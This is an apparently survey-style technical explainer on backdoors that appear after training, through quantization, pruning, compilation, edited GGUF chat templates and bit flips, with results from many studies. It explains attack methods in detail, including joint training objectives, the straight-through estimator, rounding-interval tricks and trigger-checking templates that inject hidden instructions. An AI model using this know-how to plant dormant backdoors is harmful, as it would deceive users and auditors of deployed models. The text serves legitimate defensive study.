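# Backdoors introduced after training: quantization, model conversion, compiled graphs and bit flips

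## How a trained model becomes a running one, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only under a condition the attacker has set. Early research dealt mostly with attackers who interfere with training. But a trained model usually changes several more times before anyone uses it. Engineers or volunteers make it smaller, convert it to another file format, translate it into instructions for a particular processor and load it into memory. An attacker can use each of these steps to put a backdoor into a clean model, or to activate one that had no visible effect in earlier tests.

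### Weights, classifiers and language models

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. After training, the weights are supposed to stay fixed.

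A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Given a photograph of a road sign, it computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A large language model works similarly, with tokens (words or fragments of words) as its classes. It computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model processes the whole prompt at once but generates its answer one token at a time (Basta, 2026, *Towards Green AI*).

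Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so speed depends heavily on how many bytes of weights the processor has to fetch. Shrinking the weights can therefore speed up the model, and it also saves memory. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 GB in a 16-bit format, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), which was more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time.

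### A classic backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts the result only if it scores well on test images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer can copy some of the training images, add a small pattern to each copy, give the copies a false label and train more or less as usual. The pattern is the trigger, which sets off the backdoor whenever it appears in an input.

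Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was bright. Error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a normally trained network, and in some cases it was lower. The networks failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the digits with the pixel.

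They then backdoored a classifier that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The classifier labelled 90.3% of stop signs that had the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a version without the backdoor. A real Post-it on a stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect. The user's acceptance test does not detect the backdoor because the test images contain no yellow squares.

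The same work offers an early hint that a backdoor can survive later changes to a model. The researchers retrained the last layers of the backdoored American classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new classifier scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with a trigger. A classifier built the same way from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor was still present after retraining, though weaker and much less precise.

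### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 ordinary photographs of signs and the classifier labels 950 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The tester then adds the yellow square to 200 photographs of stop signs, and the classifier labels 180 of them as speed limits, so the attack success rate is 90%. The tester leaves photographs of speed-limit signs out of the attack success rate because "speed limit" is the correct label for them.

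The attack success rate needs a baseline. If a classifier without a backdoor also mislabels 6 of the 200 altered stop signs as speed limits, then 3% is the rate to expect without a backdoor. A trigger can lower accuracy even when there is no backdoor. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the yellow square cut the average accuracy of the classifier without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. When a backdoor is dormant until the model changes, the tester needs to measure both clean accuracy and attack success before and after the change. Measuring them only on the original would miss the backdoor in a model that has 95% clean accuracy and 3% attack success before quantization, but 94% and 90% after it.

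Language-model tasks often have no single correct label. Researchers then use benchmark scores instead of clean accuracy. They count an attack as successful when the output shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as insecure code.

### How a computer stores a weight

Most training software keeps weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The 32-bit kind has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. For example, the weight 0.137 equals 1.096 × 2⁻³. The sign bit is 0 because the number is positive. The exponent field holds 124, which is −3 plus a fixed offset of 127. The mantissa holds the .096, rounded to 23 binary places, so the stored value is about 0.1369999945.

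Some of these bits matter much more than others. Changing the last bit of the mantissa moves this weight by about 0.000000015, but any change in the exponent multiplies or divides it by a power of two. Publishers also use 16-bit formats, which have the same three parts but fewer bits.

An 8-bit integer has no exponent and holds a whole number from −128 to 127. The first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, so 7 is 00000111 and −7 is 11111001.

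### Quantization

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. In its basic form,

stored value = round(w/s)

where w is the weight and s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring values. With s = 0.02, the weight 0.137 gives 6.85, and the quantizer stores 7. When the model runs, the software multiplies back and gets 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. The weight has moved by 0.003. Any other weight between 0.13 and 0.15 would also have become 7, a slack that attacks on quantized language models exploit.

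The usual 8-bit rule sets s to the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 127, so a group whose largest weight is 2.54 gets a scale of 0.02. A single weight of 25.4 would raise the scale to 0.2, and 0.137 would then be restored as 0.2. To limit the effect of such outliers, quantizers give each row or block of weights its own scale. Basta gives the typical block size as 32 to 128 weights. Some quantizers also add a whole-number offset, the zero-point, so that the range doesn't have to be centred on zero. At 4 bits there are only 16 possible stored values, so plain rounding does more harm.

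"Quantizer" here means a particular method with its settings, and a few of them recur in the research on attacks. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) handles more than 99.9% of values in 8 bits and keeps the few dimensions where extreme values occur in 16. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, a 4-bit type whose 16 levels are closest together near zero, where most weights lie, with one scale for every 64 weights. GPTQ (Frantar and colleagues) rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded so that the layer's output on sample data changes as little as possible. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses sample data to find the roughly 1% of weights that matter most and scales them up before rounding, which reduces their relative error. GGUF is a file format whose quantized types, such as Q4_K_M, store blocks of low-bit codes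 with the scales needed to read them.

LLM.int8() and NF4 prepare the weights without sample data. GPTQ and AWQ require sample data and the GGUF types can use it, so two people who apply one of these methods to the same model with different sample data may get different files, even if neither tampers with it.

### From checkpoint to deployed model

A model's publisher, usually the company or laboratory that trained it, releases the trained weights in a file called a checkpoint. The model with its weights in their original 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point form is called the full-precision model. A checkpoint with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 GB. The deployed model is the exact version that runs, after every conversion. Several people may have worked on the model between its release and its deployment.

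A developer who wants to run the model on a phone may start by pruning it, which means setting weights judged unimportant to zero or removing them. The simplest criterion is absolute size. Given the weights 0.52, −0.004, 0.137 and 0.01, a tool that prunes half would keep 0.52 and 0.137. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues distinguish between unstructured and structured pruning. Unstructured pruning discards individual weights regardless of position, which can leave the amount of computation almost unchanged. Structured pruning follows the layout of the weights and yields a more efficient model. Automatic tools choose how much to cut from each layer. In the scenario that Tian and colleagues describe, a repository tests the full-size model for backdoors, and the developer who later compresses it checks only that it is still accurate.

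Quantization to 4 bits reduces the 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, plus a little for the scales. Publishers typically release full-precision weights, and community members make the quantized GGUF files that people deploy, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models there. A publisher can sign a checkpoint cryptographically to prove where it came from. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature covers the full-precision weights, while the file on the user's machine also depends on the quantization recipe, the sample data and how the quantization tool was built.

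A quantized model can be published without anyone having run it. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, on 164 programming tasks. Seven of the files solved at most 6 tasks each. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original checkpoints, and each rebuild matched the published weights exactly, so the quantization recipe had produced the faulty weights in those five. For one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Patodiya added an importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that tells the quantizer which rounding errors matter most. With the same source weights and tool, scores at three quantization levels rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. An ordinary choice by whoever quantizes a model can therefore change its behaviour drastically, even without an attacker.

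Conversion to another file format may come before or after quantization. A volunteer who makes a GGUF file normally converts the checkpoint before quantizing it. The format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, calls for one file with all the information needed to load the model: the weights, the name of the architecture and other metadata. The file can also carry a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The program that loads the file supplies the code that performs the model's calculations.

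An ONNX file, used to move models between software frameworks, contains the model's computational graph, which is the stored list of operations and the connections between them that turns an input into an output. In a simple example from the ONNX documentation, one operation multiplies the input by a table of weights and a second adds a constant, with the weights stored inside the graph. The team that deploys the model usually converts it to ONNX, and its production machines then need only a runtime, a program that executes the graph. Conversion should leave the calculation unchanged, but converters can introduce errors. Patodiya cites a study in which a third of reported converter failures had produced ONNX models that computed the wrong thing.

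Next, the deploying team or the runtime may compile the model. A deep-learning compiler first simplifies the graph and then generates machine code for a particular processor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of simplification, in which the compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their computed results can differ slightly because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers with their compiled versions, using three compilers on two kinds of processor and 100 test inputs for each model. The outputs always differed somewhere, by less than one part in a million,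 but the labels were always the same.

Finally, the runtime loads the model into memory on the user's own machine or a hosting company's server. It may copy the weights in, or map the file so that the operating system presents its contents directly as memory. Some changes happen only at this stage. LLM.int8() can quantize a full-precision checkpoint during loading, so the quantized weights may never exist as a file that anyone could inspect. A user may also attach an adapter, a small file of extra weights whose effect the software adds to that of the base model. After loading, the weights are bits in a memory chip, and an attacker may be able to change some of them while the model runs. Rowhammer, for instance, causes bit flips by accessing neighbouring rows of the chip many times in quick succession.

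## What counts as a backdoor introduced after training

The phrase "backdoors introduced after training" covers two kinds of attack, insertion and activation. In an insertion attack, someone alters a clean model before it reaches the user or on the user's machine. A quantization tool can round weights in a direction that suits the attacker, a converter or compiler can add operations to the graph, a person can overwrite weights in the stored file, and a memory fault can change them while the model runs. In an activation attack, the publisher of a checkpoint plants a dormant backdoor by fine-tuning (training an already trained model a little further), and the user activates it by quantizing or pruning the model.

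### Insertion and activation

The attacker in an activation attack does train the model, but doesn't touch the original training data or the user's conversion, and the backdoor has no effect until that conversion. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024), the attacker fine-tunes a language model that someone else trained and releases it at full precision. The attacker can study the common quantizers but can't modify them, and has no influence over the model after uploading it. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), the victim may have outsourced the whole training to the attacker. In that case, "after training" describes only when the backdoor starts to work.

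Suppose a weight is 0.137 and the quantization scale is 0.02. A correct quantizer stores the weight as 7, but a malicious one can store 6, which the running model reads as 0.12. This is insertion, and the user could have avoided it by running a correct quantizer on the same checkpoint. A malicious publisher, by contrast, can't control how the user rounds, but can choose where the weight lies within its rounding interval, the range from 0.13 to 0.15 that becomes 7. To make a correct quantizer produce a harmful model, the publisher can first find stored values that make the quantized model misbehave, then adjust the full-precision weights within their intervals until the full-precision model behaves well.

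Compilation can also either add a backdoor or activate one already hidden in the model. In *ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), the attacker controls the compiler and uses it to add a backdoor to a clean model. In the compiler study by Chen and colleagues, the publisher crafts a model whose behaviour changes when the user compiles it with the official compiler.

In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) insert backdoors through rounding alone. They overstate the difficulty of earlier attacks when they write that these require control of both training and quantization. The attackers in the work of Egashira and Ma have to predict the quantizer but don't have to control it. The paper's claim that a small change in the quantizer can weaken or cancel such an attack is better supported.

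The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists "training-assisted" bit-flip attacks, in which the attacker prepares the model during training and changes bits in memory afterwards.

A backdoor that already works at full precision and survives the conversion belongs to neither group. Hussain, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models, Llama-2 and Code Llama, to write database queries. Half the training examples contained a trigger phrase and a command to delete a table. Quantization hardly changed Llama-2's behaviour, but it made the attack succeed less often in Code Llama, particularly at 4 bits. Because quantization did not strengthen an ordinary backdoor in either model, there is little reason to expect a backdoor to become active under quantization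 unless someone designed it to.

### Attacker positions

| Position | Must know | Controls | Is the released checkpoint clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint publisher | How the likely quantizers, pruning tools or compilers work | The released weights, but nothing after release | No, it contains a dormant backdoor |
| Adapter publisher | The public base model and the common quantizers | The adapter only | Yes, but the adapter is not |
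| Quantization service or tool | How the rounding code works | The direction in which each weight is rounded | Yes |
| Repackager | The file format and the parts to alter, such as the chat template | The redistributed file | Yes, but the redistributed copy is not |
| Compiler supplier | The form of the model's inputs and outputs | The compiled program | Yes |
| Tenant of the same machine | Usually the weights, which bits matter and where they lie in memory | Their own program and, through it, a few bits of the victim's memory | Yes |

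These are typical cases, and attackers in the same position can know different amounts. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outsiders from insiders. An outsider publishes on a public hub and can only aim at common defaults, while an insider at a vendor or integrator knows the exact quantizer in advance. An outsider can prepare for several quantizers at once, as Egashira and colleagues do by keeping each weight inside the overlap of the quantizers' rounding intervals for that weight.

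The adapter publisher has less control over the deployed model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the victim trusts the base model and gets it from someone else. The attacker can download the same base model and test quantizers on it, but doesn't know which one the victim will use.

An attacker who tampers with a quantization tool may never see the victim's model. The user runs the tampered code on the model and supplies the sample data it uses for calibration. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a hacker who publishes a package under a name resembling that of a legitimate one, a dishonest service provider, or an employee with administrative privileges.

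The term "compiler supplier" is similarly broad. Clifford and colleagues describe three routes: distributing a model already compiled, distributing a compiler as a finished program that users can't easily audit, and contributing a new component to an existing compiler. The third route's success depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review the code they accept.

A repackager needs only an account on a platform where people download models. One person can also hold several positions. For example, a volunteer who makes GGUF files both quantizes the weights and packages them.

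In five of the six positions, the publisher's checkpoint is clean, so even a perfect inspection of it would find nothing. In the remaining position, the publisher's own, the backdoor is dormant during inspection. Ma and colleagues ran four well-known detection methods on their full-precision models, and none detected the backdoor.

### Misbehaviour on every input after quantization

Suppose a coding model writes secure code at full precision but insecure code in response to nearly every request once a user has quantized it. This is a backdoor in the sense used here because the attacker chose the behaviour and the condition under which it appears, even though that condition is a change to the model rather than a pattern in the input.

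Authors disagree about whether a model has a backdoor if quantization activates its malicious behavior without a trigger in the input. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, define a quantization-conditioned backdoor as one that quantization activates and that needs no separate input trigger. Dardini and colleagues call quantization itself the trigger. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, define a trigger as an input pattern or a "computational condition", which is wide enough to include quantization. Hussain and colleagues, however, require a trigger in the input. Egashira and colleagues, who built such models, mention backdoors under data poisoning, which they distinguish from their own attack. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) treats a backdoor as one of several things an attacker can achieve through quantization, and measures it on images that carry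 a trigger.

Whether an attack uses a trigger affects how testers measure it. Without a trigger, they have no special set of inputs on which to compute an attack success rate. They have to use ordinary requests and compare the quantized model with both its full-precision version and a clean model that has gone through the same quantizer.

Other attacks need a trigger as well as the conversion. Ma and colleagues' image classifiers misbehave only if the user has quantized them and the image contains the trigger. Li and colleagues' adapters are an intermediate case. Once the base model is quantized, one adapter for content moderation labels requests about a restricted subject, such as a controlled substance, as safe. Li and colleagues write that this needs no visible trigger, which is true in that nobody has to add an odd phrase, but the subject of the request acts as a trigger.

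### Bit flips that only destroy accuracy

The exponent field of the weight 0.137 holds 124, which is 01111100 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, the field holds 252 and the weight becomes about 4.7 × 10³⁷. A number that large can overwhelm everything else in its layer, and the model may then give useless answers to every input. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the model no longer works under any condition, and even a basic accuracy test on the running model would reveal the damage.

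The coding model above also misbehaves on every input once it is quantized, but it already contained that behaviour in dormant form when its user tested it, whereas the other model contained nothing of the kind before the flip. An inserted backdoor therefore needs a trigger, or some other condition that still matters after the insertion, while a dormant backdoor can do without one. For example, a quantization tool that ruins all of a model's answers is sabotaging the model, but one that ruins only its answers to images with a small white square has inserted a backdoor.

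Childress and colleagues include untargeted attacks, in which the trigger disrupts the output without producing a particular wrong answer. Bit flips that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests from everyone would not count as a backdoor, because that behaviour, although chosen by the attacker, would not depend on any condition.

### Safety lost without an attacker

Ordinary quantization can also change whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. This is not a backdoor, since nobody chose the behaviour or the condition that triggers it, but the result can look just like an attack.

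Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, based on six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality threshold. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model quantized with GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8, so anyone who checked only quality would have approved it. AI models labelled the answers, but all ten cases remained after a second model relabelled 11,470 answers.

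Quantization doesn't always make a model refuse less often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe at 4 bits. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model went on to produce harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% before quantization. On a different test, using 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at judging harm. The third model showed no significant change.

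Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffled copies of the rounding error, and random noise of equal size, moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The pattern of the rounding error therefore mattered as well as its size. This qualifies a broader claim in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), which lists quantization alongside noise and hardware faults as generic disturbances that may be enough to weaken safety. It also helps explain why an attacker can use rounding, because different rounding errors of the same size can push a model in different directions.

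The mixed results fit the earlier literature. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews that work and reports that quantization-aware training, which adapts a model to low precision while training it, tends to weaken safety, but that findings on quantization after training are inconclusive. The two new studies got opposite results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that it refused over 20 points less often under AWQ and GPTQ, but used different prompts and quantized builds from Kaya's. The studies agree more closely on the GGUF type Q4_K_M, which changed refusal by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models and did not shift either of the two models in which Kaya had found an effect.

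Quantization sometimes brings back behaviour that developers had removed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantized models can recover up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. Rounding could explain this. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.137 to 0.141, quantizing with a scale of 0.02 rounds both values to 7, and the change disappears. The old behaviour was dormant in much the same way as planted behaviour, but nobody intended it to return.

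A large loss of safety after quantization is therefore poor evidence of an attack by itself. It should be compared with the loss in a trusted copy of the same model, quantized with the same tool and settings. If the trusted copy loses as much, an attack isn't needed to explain the loss. A changed answer to a single prompt is also poor evidence. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions showed no significant change in their overall rate of harmful answers, yet their answers received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts. Without a trusted copy, behaviour alone may not show whether a model contains a backdoor or has simply quantized badly.

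Chen and colleagues found "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models, with no attacker involved. These are input patterns that change a model's prediction after compilation. The researchers describe this as compilers unintentionally introducing backdoors. Under the definition used here, a backdoor must be planted by someone, so these triggers are compilation errors that an attacker might find and exploit.

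### Edited chat templates

A repackager can leave every weight untouched and edit only the chat template. In the attack by Fogel and colleagues, the edited template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds a hidden instruction to the start of the prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant in which the template always adds the hidden instruction and the model has to detect the trigger.

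Both cases count as backdoors because the behaviour is hidden, the attacker chose it, and it depends on a trigger. Although the model is following instructions as its developers intended, the template is part of the deployed model, and a user who downloads a GGUF file gets it together with the weights. Both works use the word "backdoor" in this way. If the operator of a service typed the same instruction into the system prompt, it would not count, because it would belong to that deployment and not to the model that people download.

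A change to a model file counts as a backdoor only if it changes the model's answers. Fogel and colleagues mention attacks that hide malware in the low-order bits of the weights without changing the answers. They also cite a flaw, since patched, that allowed a template to run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Both are serious security problems, but neither is a backdoor in this sense, because the model only carries the malicious code. An edited template that changes the answers is a backdoor, even though the weights are intact.

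## Image classifiers with backdoors that wake under quantization or pruning

In 2021, four research groups built image classifiers with backdoors that work only after the user compresses the model. Tian and colleagues built backdoors that 8-bit quantization or pruning activates, and *Qu-ANTI-zation* presented ones activated by quantization to between 4 and 8 bits. Ma and colleagues attacked two conversion tools for phones and small devices, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* presented an attack called QUASI and studied the supply of free pretrained models.

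### How rounding errors add up

A single rounding error hardly affects a classifier, so the attacker needs many errors that together shift its output in the same direction when the trigger is present.

Suppose a classifier scores an image of a stop sign 0.15 lower for "speed limit" than for "stop". A white square in the corner of the image changes ten inputs from 0 to 1, and each of these inputs has a weight of 0.011 towards "speed limit". At full precision, the square adds 0.11 to the "speed limit" score, leaving it 0.04 below "stop". A quantizer with a scale of 0.02 rounds each of the ten weights up to 0.02, so the square adds 0.20 and "speed limit" scores 0.05 higher than "stop". Without the square, the ten weights add nothing in either version.

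A real network has millions of weights in many layers, too many to arrange by hand, so the attacker uses the training program to search for a suitable arrangement.

### The joint training objective

Let f be the full-precision model and f_c the compressed model that the user's tool will make from it. Let x be an ordinary image with correct label y, x′ the same image with the trigger added, and t the label the attacker wants. The attacker trains f to minimise the sum of four penalties:

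loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y) + ℓ(f_c(x), y) + ℓ(f_c(x′), t)

Here ℓ is a standard penalty, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the desired label.

- ℓ(f(x), y) keeps the full-precision model accurate on ordinary images.
- ℓ(f(x′), y) makes it give the correct label even when the trigger is present, so the backdoor stays dormant.
- ℓ(f_c(x), y) keeps the compressed model accurate, so that a user who checks its accuracy notices nothing.
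- ℓ(f_c(x′), t) makes the compressed model give the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

Tian and colleagues give the four terms equal weight in their quantization experiments and make a new compressed copy of the model at every training step. *Qu-ANTI-zation* sums the penalty for the attacker's label over several bit-widths, so that the backdoor in one model works for users who choose different bit-widths. Its formula has no term for the quantized model's accuracy on ordinary images, so that accuracy has to carry over from the full-precision model.

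### Why rounding blocks training, and the straight-through estimator

A training program adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. With a scale of 0.02, rounding stores both 0.137 and 0.138 as 7, so moving a weight from one to the other doesn't change the compressed model's loss, and the gradient is zero. The stored value changes only when the weight crosses the edge of its rounding interval, and then it jumps. The training program therefore couldn't use the loss terms for the compressed model to adjust the weights.

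The straight-through estimator avoids this problem. It computes the model's output with the rounded weights, but computes the gradients as if rounding had left each weight unchanged. Suppose the loss would fall if the restored value 0.14 were smaller. The estimator applies the gradient for that value to the underlying weight of 0.137, and training lowers the weight in small steps to 0.135, 0.133, 0.131 and 0.129. The stored value doesn't change during the first three steps, but drops to 6 when the fourth takes the weight below 0.13.

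The estimator is a standard part of quantization-aware training. The attacker uses the same method to make the quantized model classify images with the trigger differently from the original model.

### Results for quantization

*Qu-ANTI-zation* tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The CIFAR-10 results for three standard networks were as follows, with clean accuracy first and attack success second:

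| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.7% / 29.3% | 85.7% / 30.8% | 81.6% / 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 93.3% / 11.3% | 91.4% / 99.2% | 88.6% / 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.3% / 9.2% | 91.2% / 96.6% | 79.8% / 99.9% |

A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images already belong to the target class, so an attack success rate that counts them would be about 10% even without a working backdoor. Compared with that baseline, the backdoors in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 were inactive at full precision, while the one in VGG16 was already partly active, and 8-bit quantization barely changed it. On Tiny ImageNet, where the same baseline would be 0.5%, attack success at full precision was 0.4% for two of the networks but 22.1% for ResNet18. After quantization, it was between 94% and 100% for all three.

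Quantization had much less effect on conventional backdoors. When the researchers put one in each of 40 small networks and then quantized the networks, the attack success rate changed by about 10 percentage points on average.

The same method can work without a trigger pattern. In one variant, the attacker picks a single image in advance and trains the quantized model to mislabel it. At 8 bits, this worked in all ten attempts with VGG16, nine of ten with ResNet18 and one of ten with MobileNetV2. At 4 bits it worked every time, but ResNet18's accuracy on the whole test set had dropped to 10.9%, so that classifier was broken in general.

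Tian and colleagues trained six combinations of network and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic signs. They trained each combination five times with different target classes. At full precision, the models correctly labelled at least 91% of images with the trigger, close to their accuracy on ordinary images. After 8-bit quantization, average attack success was above 99% in three combinations. In the other three it was 88.1%, 80.0% and 73.9%, and varied widely between runs. The 80.0%, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, has a standard deviation of 37 points, which is what four near-perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Success also depended on which layers the attacker quantized during training. In a simpler version of the attack on the same network, average success was 42.3% when the attacker quantized every layer during training and 99.1% when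 the attacker quantized only the later layers, although the user's tool quantized all the layers in both cases.

### Training the backdoor first and hiding it afterwards

Ma and colleagues saw the same instability. With a joint objective, the accuracy of their 8-bit ResNet18 fell after about 50 passes through the training data and then fluctuated together with attack success. They blame the conflict between terms in the objective that reward opposite labels for the same image.

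The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored classifier, which keeps its backdoor when quantized. The attacker then fine-tunes the full-precision model until it ignores the trigger, while keeping each weight inside its rounding interval and each layer's scale fixed. The quantized weights, and therefore the quantized model's backdoor, stay almost the same.

They tried this on nine combinations of three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Attack success was at most 1.04% at full precision and at least 98.79% after conversion with TensorFlow Lite. On inputs without the trigger, the converted models' accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of backdoor-free models converted the same way. Ten repetitions gave nearly identical results. With PyTorch Mobile, a VGG16 model went from 0.7% attack success to 99.5% on both processor types they tested.

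This is much more reliable than the results of Tian and colleagues, although the near-perfect combinations in that work show that the joint objective can succeed. However, the attacker has to imitate the quantizer closely. TensorFlow Lite's integer arithmetic was so slow on the researchers' computer that one pass through the training data would have taken about 83 hours, so they wrote an emulator that did it in about two minutes. When they reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changes to the tool's implementation could not prevent it, because it results from the general design of quantization after training.

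QUASI also reached attack success near 100%, though Ma and colleagues give 82.0% as its lowest result. Its researchers point out that a user who finds that a quantized model misbehaves may check the supplier's full-precision model, find nothing wrong, and have no evidence that the supplier is to blame.

### Pruning

In the pruning version, the compressed copy f_c is the pruned network. Tian and colleagues removed whole filters, the small grids of weights that a layer slides across an image, starting with those whose weights had the smallest sum of absolute values. The remaining weights keep their exact values, so their gradients can be computed as usual. The filters that pruning will remove can cancel the trigger's effect in the full model.

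The attacker therefore has to know which filters the tool will remove. An automatic tool bases each layer's pruning rate on the finished model and some validation images, but the attacker needs those rates to train the model. Tian and colleagues first train a clean model and run the tool on it. They use the resulting rates to train the backdoored model, run the tool on that, and repeat if the rates have changed. The first attempt was usually close enough.

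When the user pruned the expected 30% overall, average attack success ranged from 89.5% to 99.4%. Pruning reduced accuracy more than quantization had. The loss was at most 2.3 points in five of the six combinations and about 4 points in the sixth, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who doesn't know the pruning rate can train against a range of rates. At each training step, Tian and colleagues made three pruned copies of the model, one at 30%, one at 50% and one at a random rate in between, and averaged their penalties. Attack success then stayed above 89% throughout the range, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB at 30%, where it was 65%. Attacks trained only for 30% pruning were often much less effective at other rates. The attack also still worked after some changes to the rule for choosing which filters to prune.

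Pruning tools often fine-tune the model on its original training data to recover lost accuracy. The experiments favour the attacker by omitting this step, on the grounds that the user may not have the data. *Qu-ANTI-zation* found that fine-tuning all the layers on a small part of the training data removed its quantization backdoor. If the same is true of pruning, a user who follows the usual procedure could remove the backdoor by accident.

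### When the user's settings differ

Full integer quantization rounds both a model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. To set the scales for the activations, the quantization tool runs some calibration images through the model and measures how large the activations get. Because the attacker doesn't control these images, Tian and colleagues trained the backdoor to depend only on the rounding of the weights.

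This worked only in part. They calibrated each model with images from its own training set, with similar images and with photographs of house numbers. The most reliable backdoors hardly changed. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, attack success fell from 99.9% to 98.9% with house numbers. For VGG-16 on GTSRB, it fell from 88.1% to 79.4% with Chinese traffic signs and to 56.5% with house numbers. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points, so the user would have had no sign that the choice of images mattered. Ma and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 model with the kind of images it was trained on, with similar images and with traffic signs, and attack success was at least 99.7% each time. Their backdoors also worked in two other TensorFlow Lite modes, which treat activations differently but round the weights in the same way.

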